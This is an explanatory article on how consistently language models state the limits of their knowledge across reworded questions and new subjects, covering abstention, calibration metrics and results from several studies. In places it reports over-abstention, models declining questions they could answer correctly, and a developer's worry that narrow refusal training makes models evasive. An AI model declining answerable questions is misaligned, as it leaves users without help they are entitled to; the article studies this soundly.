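# Do language models report the limits of their knowledge consistently? Rewording, new domains and how both are tested

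## What does it mean for a language model to know what it does not know?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers factual questions from what it learned in training. It can also decline to answer, or answer and add that it is unsure. Researchers want to know whether its refusals and expressions of doubt match what it can actually answer. A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to settle. Someone asks a model one question in each of three new conversations: "Which river runs through Kilkenny?", "Kilkenny stands on which river?" and "What's the name of the river in Kilkenny?" The model correctly answers "the Nore" to the first two but replies to the third that it doesn't have that information.

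Only the words of the question changed. Real models are unsteady in much this way. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put paraphrased questions to 13 models and graded every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 earned more than one of those grades on about 30% of its questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, even with the randomness in its output switched off. (Some of those switches were between right and wrong answers, with no declining involved.)

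### Two boundaries

A model's *knowledge boundary* is the line between the questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot. Its *stated boundary* is the line between the questions it answers and those it declines or marks as unsure. *Self-knowledge* is the ability to tell which questions it would get right, and it keeps the two boundaries close together. A model makes confident errors when its stated boundary is too wide, and when the boundary is too narrow it declines questions it would have answered correctly, which is called *over-abstention*.

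The word "can" in the first definition leaves open whether the model must answer correctly under just one wording of a question or under every wording. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) place a fact inside the boundary if at least one wording elicits the right answer with a probability above some threshold over one half. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) draws an outer boundary around what at least one wording can elicit and an inner boundary around what the model gets right under every wording tested.

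The gap between these readings can be large. Yin and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a set of simple facts. It got 34% right with one randomly chosen wording per fact, 55% when a correct answer to any of the ready-made paraphrases counted, and 71% when an algorithm searched for the best wording with the same meaning. The search rarely fed the model the answer, since on a set of false "facts" it got the model to produce the false answer only 3.4% of the time. Llama 2 is small and old by now, so we can infer little about current models from these percentages, but anyone measuring what a model knows still has to choose a definition.

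The river is inside the model's knowledge boundary on the generous reading, which makes the third reply over-abstention, but outside it on the strict reading. Faghih and colleagues defend the generous reading by arguing that a model is very unlikely to get a free-form answer right by luck, since thousands of cities could be the capital of France, for example. The argument is weaker when there are few plausible answers, as with rivers in Ireland.

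### Reasons to abstain

*Abstention* means declining to give a definite answer because knowledge or information is missing, which can happen in three ways. The model may lack a fact that somebody has, such as the maiden name of a minor engineer's grandmother, which may be recorded in a parish register but not in the training data. The question may lack necessary information, as when someone asks how long the drive to Cork takes without giving a starting point. Or the answer may be something nobody knows, such as the exact number of people alive on the day the Great Pyramid was finished.

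No model can answer a question with no starting point, so a tester can label it unanswerable once and reuse the label for every model. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes AbstentionBench as a test of abstention across a range of such unanswerable scenarios. Missing facts take more work to test because they differ from model to model. The tester must find out what each model gets right before judging whether it was right to decline.

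A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still know how. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts refusing a harmful request as abstention too, since the user gets no answer whether the model lacks the knowledge or withholds it. But a tally that mixes the two kinds of refusal reveals little about self-knowledge. The benchmark *Know2Guess* (2026) separates them by giving the model one label for answers that are unknown or impossible to determine and another for genuine policy or safety restrictions.

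### Finding out what a model knows

An *elicitation method* is a procedure for finding out whether a model knows something. The simplest is to ask the question and check whether the reply amounts to "I don't know". To recognise such replies, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) used a list of phrases, including "IDK", "Not known" and "None of the above". Faghih and colleagues had four other language models grade each reply, and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed.

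To measure *verbalised confidence*, the tester lets the model answer, then asks how likely the answer is to be right, in words or as a number. This works with any chatbot, including those whose inner workings a company keeps private. But the model generates this number like any other text, and it is often too high. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and found nearly all of its stated scores bunched at the extremes.

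*P(True)* measures a model's confidence from a probability rather than from what the model writes. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had the model propose an answer, then showed it the question and that answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the "True" option. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were close to 50% and poorly calibrated; adding examples helped. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, at least for short answers. Judging its own work seems to be harder for a model than judging other people's, perhaps because a model tends to produce answers that it also rates as plausible.

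The same study introduced *P(IK)*, for "probability that I know", which needs no proposed answer. The researchers asked the model each training question 30 times. If 20 answers were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to a training set. They then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the label from the question alone. Owain Evans, credited in a footnote, pointed out that a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will seem to "know" the answer about three-quarters of the time if it picks numbers at random.

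A tester can also leave the randomness on, ask the same question ten or twenty times, and check how far the replies agree. "The Nore" and "It's the River Nore" should count as one answer, so the better methods group replies by meaning. The share of replies in a group can then serve as the confidence in that answer. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures the spread over all the groups. Its simplest form is $H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of replies in group $i$. Ten replies that all mean the Nore give zero. Eight for the Nore and two for the Barrow give 0.50, and an even split between the two gives 0.69.

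All this assumes that a model's answers vary when it is unsure and agree when it knows, but agreement can also come from a misconception. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and drew three more replies to each question. All three repeated the error in four of the nine cases, and in two of eight cases for Anthropic's Sonnet. These samples are tiny, but they are enough to show that this happens.

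A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is correct from its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing a reply) instead of its words. Researchers train the probe on activations from many questions, after marking which answers were correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use that information when deciding whether to answer.

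These methods can contradict one another. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compares six of them on small and mid-sized open models. In the worst case, with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on questions about everyday situations, asking for a confidence score and adding a "none of the above" option gave the same verdict on only 7% of questions. Agreement this low is largely due to some methods rejecting far more questions than others, so two methods can disagree on nearly every question without either being random. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model's confidence score may not match what it does when it is free to decline. The paper therefore tests whether a model is more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

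### Ten answers, scored

In this made-up example, a model answers ten questions, six of them correctly, and two elicitation methods each give a confidence for every answer.

| Question | Answer | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | right | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | right | 75% | 60% |
| 4 | right | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | right | 75% | 60% |
| 6 | wrong | 75% | 60% |
| 7 | right | 25% | 60% |
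| 8 | wrong | 25% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 25% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 25% | 60% |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers marked 75%, three-quarters should be right. Score A manages this exactly: both answers at 100% are right, as are three of the four at 75% and one of the four at 25%. The usual way to put a number on any mismatch is to sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps:

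$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ the number overall, $\text{acc}_b$ the share correct in the bin and $\text{conf}_b$ its average confidence. Score A gets zero, which is perfect. So does score B, which puts 60% on everything and is right to, since 60% of the answers are correct. It is also useless for deciding which questions to decline.

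The *area under the ROC curve*, or *AUROC*, shows the difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. Under score A, the right answer has the higher confidence in 17 pairs, ties in 6 and has the lower confidence in 1, so the AUROC is (17 + 3)/24, or 0.83. Under score B, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

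In use, a model would answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. With score A and a threshold of 50%, the model answers six questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 60% and risk is 17%. A threshold of 100% lowers risk to zero and coverage to 20%. With no threshold, coverage is 100% and risk is 40%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a curve, and Wen and colleagues list the area under it among the standard summaries (lower is better). Score B doesn't produce such a curve, because at any threshold the model answers either all ten questions or none.

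Even score A, with zero calibration error, leads to mistakes on individual questions. At the 50% threshold, the model answers question 6 incorrectly and declines question 7, even though its answer to question 7 was right. Calibration on the whole set also doesn't guarantee calibration on a part of it. If questions 6, 8, 9 and 10 are the chemistry questions, score A averages 37.5% on chemistry and score B averages 60%, but the model gets all four wrong.

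Matta and colleagues make both of these objections to calibration as the main yardstick, and their results show how much the choice of method matters. On SimpleQA questions, agreement among repeated samples had an AUROC of 0.83 for the Qwen model, compared with 0.56 for verbalised confidence and 0.60 for a version of P(True). They also used repeated sampling to compare the model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, once it had the answer to the first. The second step can't be harder than the whole question, yet the model's confidence was lower on the second step for 31% of the questions. Either the model's beliefs are inconsistent or repeated sampling doesn't measure them properly, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

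### Where the two questions came from

Work on calibration is older, but the study of self-knowledge in language models took shape with Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When they replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. That change isn't strictly a rewording, but it raised the question of whether a model's stated limits depend on how someone asks. Their work also raised the question of whether self-knowledge transfers to new domains. A model trained only on trivia to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, could partly do so for arithmetic and code.

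They also raised the possibility, still not ruled out, that a model trained to predict P(IK) might only be learning how hard a question is for anybody. To check, they compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found a clearer advantage in self-prediction. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict simple features of its own replies, such as whether a number it gave would be even, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. Llama's predictions about itself were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's.

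*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), however, found that a model's reports about itself fit other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. On capability, models largely agree about which subjects are hard, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation is specific to one model. Much of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore be a decent general idea of what language models find difficult.

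A model could decline the right questions using only a general sense of which ones are difficult, and for many purposes that would be enough. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), which mapped the knowledge boundaries of five open models at 1.58 million points each, suggests where this would fail. The models largely lacked the same facts, but the facts they knew varied from model to model, and a general sense of difficulty can't identify which of those a particular model knows.

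## Why should a model's stated limits stay the same across wordings and subjects?

The model in the Kilkenny example named the river under two wordings of the question and declined to answer under a third. Whether this inconsistency does harm depends on what answers and abstentions are worth.

### The cost of a flip

Give a correct answer one point, an abstention zero and a wrong answer minus $L$, where $L$ is the number of correct answers it takes to make up for one mistake. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth on average

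$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. That fraction is the threshold, $t$. It is 50% when $L$ is 1, 75% when $L$ is 3 and 90% when $L$ is 9.

Suppose that the penalty $L$ for a wrong answer is 1 point and that the model has an 80% chance of being right under each of two wordings. Answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points each time, so the model should answer both. If it answers only one, it gives up an average of 0.6 points. If its chance were 30%, answering would lose an average of 0.4 points each time, so it should decline both. On either side of the threshold, the same decision is better for both wordings, so a model that answers only one makes a mistake on one of them.

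In general, a wrong decision loses $(1+L)\,\lvert p-t\rvert$ points, so the loss grows with the distance between the chance $p$ and the threshold $t$. With $L = 1$, a flip loses 0.9 points if $p$ is 95% but only 0.04 if $p$ is 52%. A plain count of flips treats both the same.

Making a model more consistent can raise or lower its score. A model that answers two wordings out of three, with an 80% chance of being right each time it answers, averages 0.4 points. If it always answers, the average rises to 0.6, and if it always declines, the average falls to zero. A model that declines every question is perfectly consistent but useless, so any measure of consistency needs to be reported with coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

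The argument holds only if the rewording changes neither $p$ nor $L$. The serious objections are that it does change one or the other.

### Users and testers see one wording

People usually ask a question only once and can't see how the model would have replied to a different wording. "I don't know" is informative only to the extent that it depends on what the model knows. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions people ask it and declines 90% of those it doesn't know. If it also declines 10% of those it does know, 90% of the questions it declines are ones it doesn't know. If awkward wordings raise that 10% to 40%, the share falls to 69%, and the model could have answered nearly a third of the questions it declined.

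Wording also causes problems for testers. A test with a thousand questions, each worded only one way, can still give a fair estimate of how often a model abstains overall if the wordings resemble those of real users, because the effects of individual wordings partly cancel out. But the instruction above the questions is usually the same throughout, so its effect doesn't cancel out.

Testing with a single wording can also distort comparisons between models. When Yin and colleagues tested each fact in one randomly chosen wording, GPT-2 got 9% right and the larger GPT-J got 23%. With the best wordings their search found, the scores were 48% and 56%. GPT-2's score went from less than half of GPT-J's to about 85% of it. On a second set of facts, it went from a quarter of GPT-J's score to half. Both models are old, and these scores count correct answers rather than abstentions, but a test of abstention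 that uses one prompt could be distorted in the same way.

A developer may train a model to say "I don't know" on trivia, but users will also ask it about tenancy law and knitting patterns. If the model admits ignorance only when a question resembles the training questions, users can't take a confident answer about tenancy law as a sign that it knows the subject. Unfamiliar questions are also where users most need the model to admit ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists questions unlike the training data among the causes of error. One of its examples is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which a model may get wrong if it has rarely seen the question in that form.

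### What developers ask for

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to admit when it is unsure or doesn't know, and to avoid expressing beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". This rules out false modesty as well as bluffing, and elsewhere they warn against treating an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. The standard is the confidence the model actually has, so if rewording a question really does lower that confidence, an honest report of it has to fall too.

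The same document explains why Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, and its reasoning also applies to new subjects. Anthropic currently believes that training a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. In its example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't serve the person, might generalise this into caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Similarly, a model trained to decline one kind of question could plausibly become evasive in general. Anthropic offers no experiment on abstention to support this working view of training.

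OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report that the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague, though three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI. The ranking fits every value of $L$ above zero, so it penalizes mistakes but doesn't set the threshold.

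### Stating the threshold

Most tests unintentionally set the confidence threshold for answering at zero. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scale may still put an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

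They propose writing a *confidence target* into the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and adds that a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. This penalty comes from rearranging the formula above, so a target of 75% gives a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for this target, which doesn't fit its own formula; the 2026 paper gives 3.) Some human exams already state the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. Developers can also include such penalties in training rewards.

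Without a stated target, there is usually no single best model, because a low penalty for wrong answers favors models that guess and a high penalty favors models that decline when unsure. In the 2026 paper's example from SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Although o4-mini is more accurate, it scores about −56 points per hundred questions when the penalty $L$ for a wrong answer is 1, and GPT-5-mini scores about −5.

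The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's rate of non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. This large shift in its stated boundary was appropriate because the instruction changed $L$. A test that treated the instruction as a mere rewording would have wrongly recorded a large inconsistency.

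Kalai and colleagues call a model *behaviourally calibrated* if, at every confidence target, it answers when its chance of being right is above the target and declines when it is below. A tester can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, without asking the model for a confidence score.

The 2026 paper tried targets of 0, 50%, 75% and 90% on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models when the tests ran in February 2026. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the target rose. Stating a penalty of 1 also improved their scores under that penalty. GPT-5, for instance, went from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. But the models weren't cautious enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining all 4,326 questions.

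Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model has to infer the stakes from the conversation. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. This makes it harder to say what counts as a rewording. Someone may ask for the river in Kilkenny because of a pub quiz, or because an insurance form asks about flood risk. The fact is the same, but a model with an 80% chance of being right should answer if $L$ is 1 and decline if $L$ is 9. Hints can also change the model's chance of being right. If the user adds that the river's name starts with N, that chance goes up, and the model may be right to answer where it had refused before.

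### When the wording changes what the model can retrieve

A harder objection concerns prompts that differ only in wording. A model doesn't look facts up in a table, and some wordings call up a fact more reliably than others. *Invariance* means making the same decision for every wording of a question, while *tracking* means basing the decision on the model's real chance of being right under the wording it was given. If that chance differs between wordings, a model may be unable to do both.

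Here is the river question again, with invented chances and $L$ at 1.

| Wording | Chance of being right | Value of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Which river runs through Kilkenny? | 90% | 0.8 |
| Kilkenny stands on which river? | 80% | 0.6 |
| What's the name of the river in Kilkenny? | 30% | −0.4 |

An invariant model averages 0.33 points if it answers all three and zero if it declines all three. A model that decides by its chance of being right on each wording answers the first two and declines the third, averaging 0.47. So the refusal in the original example may have been the best decision available, and the problem may be that the model recalls the fact less reliably under some wordings. If it could retrieve the river as well under the third wording as under the second, it could answer all three, average 0.67 and be invariant too.

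Yin and colleagues classify facts by whether a model can answer correctly under different wordings. A fact is *prompt-agnostic* if the model's probability of giving the right answer is above a set threshold under every wording, *unanswerable* if it is below the threshold under every wording, and *prompt-sensitive* otherwise. If their threshold equals the $t$ of the decision rule, the model should answer every wording of a question about a prompt-agnostic fact and decline every wording of a question about an unanswerable one, so invariance and tracking conflict only over prompt-sensitive facts.

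Prompt-sensitive facts can be a large group. In the Llama 2 tests described earlier, the model scored 37 percentage points higher with the best wording found by searching than with a random one. The model would have got a fact right with a random wording too if it knew that fact under every wording, so the gain must come from prompt-sensitive facts. They therefore made up roughly 37% or more of the facts tested on this old model.

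The number of facts that look prompt-sensitive also grows as the tester tries more wordings. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* points out that a tester can check only some of the possible wordings. Each extra wording can remove a fact from the prompt-agnostic group but can't add one, and a longer search for a wording that works can only shrink the unanswerable group.

To tell a bad decision from bad retrieval, a tester has to find out what the model would have said if it had answered. The GPT-5-mini result allows a rough estimate of this across a whole test. When the model had to guess, its non-answers fell by 61.7 percentage points, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8. If its results on the questions it was already answering stayed about the same, it got about 9% of the formerly declined ones right. Most of its refusals were therefore good decisions under almost any penalty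 for wrong answers. Making the same comparison for each wording of each question would show whether the model is really less likely to be right on the wordings it declines.

*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that context, like paraphrase, can make an answerable question unanswerable even though the underlying fact stays the same. According to the knowledge-boundary survey, false statements in the prompt can mislead a model that has the right knowledge, and irrelevant details can distract it. Some models give a correct answer and then abandon it under persuasion. By the tracking standard, a model that is about to be misled would do better to abstain, though ignoring the false statement would be better still.

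A model's decision to answer or decline should therefore depend on what it can retrieve at that moment. It is reasonable to want the system as a whole to make the same decision across wordings, but only if this comes from better retrieval under the wordings where retrieval is weak. A developer could also achieve this consistency by making the model decline under wordings where it can retrieve the answer.

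### One threshold, different rates of abstention

A model that applies the same decision rule to every subject should abstain more often in the subjects it knows less well. Kalai and colleagues contrast capital cities, which appear often in training text, with the birthdays of obscure people, which may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. *Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. They prove that right after this stage, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn should be at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

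Suppose a model faces 100 questions about capitals and 100 about birthdays, with $L$ at 3 and the threshold therefore at 75%. It has a 95% chance of being right on 98 of the capitals and 30 of the birthdays, and almost no chance on the rest, so it should decline 2 capitals and 70 birthdays. If a developer evens out the rates so that the model declines 36 of each, it will decline 34 capitals it would probably get right, losing an expected 0.8 points on each, and answer 34 birthdays it would almost certainly get wrong, losing about 3 points on each. Equalizing the rates therefore lowers its expected score by about 129 points.

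Aiming for equal error rates across subjects would also be a mistake. If a model has a 99% chance of being right on each question in one subject and an 80% chance on each question in another, it should answer every question in both. It will then get 1% of its answers wrong in the first subject and 20% wrong in the second, even though it made no bad decisions about whether to answer.

A model should apply the same confidence threshold for answering in every subject when mistakes are equally serious. To test this, a researcher can pick questions from two subjects on which the model has about the same chance of being right, say 60%, and compare how often it declines them. If it declines most of the chemistry questions and answers most of the football ones, the reason can't be a difference in knowledge, but it could still be a difference in stakes, since a wrong answer about mixing cleaning products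 can do more damage than one about a cup final. Stating the same penalty for wrong answers in every prompt would rule that out.

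## How much does rewording change what a model says it knows?

Published results range from almost no change to almost complete change. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found that rewording the instructions in their prompts barely changed the confidence that models stated. When Zhao and colleagues put one solved example before each question, one method of detecting gaps in a model's knowledge flagged almost none of the questions it had flagged without the example. Much of the difference between these results comes from what the researchers changed and how they measured the effects.

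### Counting changed decisions

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions, each in two wordings. The model declines 20 questions under each wording, but only 10 of them are the same. So it declines 10 questions both times, answers 70 both times and declines the other 20 under only one wording.

*Decision consistency* is the share of questions that get the same decision both times, here (10 + 70)/100, or 0.80. The *rejected-set overlap* looks only at the declined questions. It divides the number declined both times by the number declined at least once, which gives 10/30, or 0.33. The *accepted-set overlap* does the same for the answered questions and comes to 70/90, or 0.78. Zhao and colleagues combine the two overlaps in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

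$$\frac{2\cdot\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{7}{9}}{\frac{1}{3}+\frac{7}{9}}\approx 0.47$$

The same replies therefore score 0.80, 0.47 or 0.33, depending on the measure.

Much of the 0.80 could also come from chance. A model that declined 20 questions at random under each wording would, on average, decline 4 both times and answer 64 both times, for a decision consistency of 0.68. The example model's 0.80 is only three-eighths of the way from there to perfect agreement. The random model's rejected-set overlap would be about 0.11 and its harmonic mean about 0.19.

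These chance levels depend on how often the model declines. A model that declines at random has a decision consistency of about 0.90 if it declines 5% of questions and 0.50 if it declines half. Without the rate of declining, readers can't tell whether a reported consistency of 0.90 is well above chance or no better than chance.

### Spaces, typos and shuffled options

Zhao and colleagues tested whether each of their six elicitation methods was consistent with itself. The methods are reading the probability of the chosen answer, asking for a confidence score, applying a probe, asking the model whether its answer is true, asking whether it needs more information, and adding a "none of the above" option. Each method classifies every question as one the model knows the answer to or one it should decline. They tested six open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions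 about academic subjects (from the benchmark MMLU) and 1,000 about everyday situations (from HellaSwag).

The researchers inserted extra spaces, put a typo in one word of the question, or shuffled the options so that the right answer always moved. For three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the harmonic mean of the overlaps on the academic questions ranged from 0.27 to 0.86. The lowest came from using the "none of the above" method on OLMo 2 after shuffling, and the highest from adding spaces and asking Llama 3.1 whether it needed more information. Shuffling generally lowered the overlap the most.

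The fourth change was to add a solved example, such as 2 + 2 or the capital of France. The harmonic mean fell as low as 0.04, for Mistral with the method of asking the model whether it needs more information. The example included that question with the reply "No", which Mistral seems to have copied. Decision consistency was still 0.79, because the method had already accepted most questions without the example. This is hardly a rewording, since the example shows the model which reply to give.

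Decision consistency is hard to compare between methods because the level expected by chance differs. On Mistral with shuffled options, the "none of the above" method had a decision consistency of 0.93, and asking whether the answer was true had 0.63. The overlaps imply that the first method rejected about 6% of questions and the second about half, so chance would give them roughly 0.89 and 0.50. That puts them about 36% and 26% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, a much smaller difference than the raw scores suggest. The harmonic mean, which ranks the two methods the other way round at 0.39 and 0.46, doesn't solve this problem because its chance level varies too.

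*Abstain F1*, a common summary score, showed almost none of this. It combines the share of rejections that are justified with the share of real knowledge gaps that the method finds. When Mistral judged whether its own answers were true, the score was 0.50 both with the original prompts and with spaces, typos and shuffles. The method rejected different questions after the changes but did about equally well overall.

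Even a method with steady verdicts could accept wrong answers. For Mistral, the method based on answer probabilities reached a harmonic mean of 0.97 when the researchers added a solved example, the best result in the main comparison. But Mistral gave the same answer both times to only 68% of the questions the method accepted both times. Two different answers to a multiple-choice question can't both be right, so the method accepted at least one wrong answer on nearly a third of these questions.

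Part of the instability came from how the cut-offs were chosen. Several methods produce a score, and the researchers used the cut-off that worked best on a separate set of questions. Some cut-offs were 0.98, which rejects nearly everything, and others were 0.01, which accepts nearly everything. For Mistral's confidence scores on the everyday questions, the harmonic mean after shuffling was only 0.05, and replacing unreasonable cut-offs with 0.5 raised it to 0.48. With typos, the same change raised the harmonic mean from 0.13 to 0.41 but lowered decision consistency from 0.87 to 0.58, because the method no longer rejected almost everything.

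Larger models weren't reliably more consistent across rewordings. In the Llama 3 family, the method based on answer probabilities became slightly more consistent with size, while the "none of the above" method was most consistent at 3 billion parameters and less so at 70 billion.

Zhao and colleagues say they are testing the methods, not the models, and attribute the inconsistency to the methods. Their comparison between methods supports this, because when two methods disagree about the same model and prompt, at least one must be wrong. The pair that agreed on only 7% of the everyday questions agreed on 54% of the academic ones. The evidence is weaker when a single method changes its result. Shuffling the options may lower Mistral's chance of being right, so a switch from "knows" to "doesn't know" could be correct.

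### Paraphrased questions

Faghih and colleagues studied what models do when they are free to decline. GPT-4.1-mini wrote paraphrases, following cues such as "reorder the clauses" or a request for a casual or formal tone. The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each remaining paraphrase asked for the same thing as the original, and a second, smaller model checked that the two implied each other.

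The main measure, the *mismatch rate*, is how often the grade for the original wording (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differs from the most common grade across the wordings. On SimpleQA, it ranged from 2% to 22% across the 13 models. The *disagreement rate*, the share of questions whose wordings received at least two different grades, ranged from 4% to 47%.

If rewording a question turns a right answer into a wrong one, the model hasn't changed what it says it knows, because it answered both times. The published tables don't separate these changes from switches between answering and declining, but they give a minimum for the switches. GPT-4o's grade changed on 19.1% of questions when they were reworded. It got 19.8% of the original questions right and lost the "correct" grade on 31.9% of those, or 6.3% of all questions. It gained a "correct" grade on 3.6% of the other 80.2%, or 2.9%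 of all questions. Subtracting both from 19.1% leaves 9.9% of questions where the grade changed but was never "correct", so GPT-4o must have gone from a wrong answer to no answer, or the reverse.

The true figure may be higher, because some changes into or out of "correct" may also have been switches between answering and declining. The same subtraction for other models gives this:

| Model | Declined, original wording | Declined, paraphrases | Grade changed | Switched between answering and declining, at least |
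|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.4% | 65.1% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 63.6% | 19.1% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.4% | 5.3% | 6.9% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.5% | 54.9% | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 28.0% | 34.6% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.1% | 97.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Paraphrasing changed what the model said it knew on at least one question in ten for GPT-4o and one in twenty for GPT-4.1. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B, this accounts for nearly all the changes, mainly because these models rarely get a SimpleQA question right in any wording.

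The two steadiest models in the table are steady because they treat almost every question the same way. Qwen 2.5 7B declines almost everything, and GPT-4.1-mini answers almost everything and gets about 80% of the questions wrong. Two randomly chosen wordings of a question get different grades about 3% of the time for Qwen 2.5 7B and 14% of the time for GPT-4.1. If each model's grades were assigned at random in their usual proportions, the figures would be about 6% and 60%. Corrected for chance, GPT-4.1 is roughly three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and Qwen 2.5 7B is only about halfway.

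Most of the models in the table declined more often when the question was a paraphrase. For GPT-4o, right answers fell from 19.8% to 17.4% and wrong ones from 24.4% to 19.1%. With a penalty $L$ of 1 for a wrong answer, its score rose from −4.6 to −1.7 points per hundred questions. Right answers made up about 31% of the net drop in answers, so declining was the better choice at any threshold above 31%. These totals don't show which questions moved in the opposite direction, but they are consistent with GPT-4o recalling less under the paraphrases and declining accordingly. It could have recalled less because it had seen the published questions in training. Faghih and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, since models also got some paraphrases right after failing on the original.

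Letting a model reason at length before answering didn't always make it more consistent. Averaged over all four benchmarks, two of which were mathematical, reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more consistent. On SimpleQA, however, the 32-billion-parameter model's grade changed on 20.5% of questions with reasoning and 15.0% without. Reasoning also made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models less consistent on SimpleQA, but made the 1.7-billion-parameter model more consistent.

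### Confidence that hardly moves

Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models of 7 to 123 billion parameters. They paired each question with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and kept the question itself the same. They also switched off the randomness in the models' output.

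They define *robustness* from the standard deviation of the confidence scores each question receives under the different instructions:

$$\text{robustness}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{SD}(c_{i1},c_{i2},\dots)$$

where $c_{im}$ is the confidence for question $i$ under instruction $m$ and $N$ is the number of questions. Verbalised confidence scored 0.98 or 0.99 on all four sets of questions. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so the scale really runs from 0.5 to 1, but 0.99 is still close to the top. The least robust method, a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of its answer, scored between 0.86 and 0.92.

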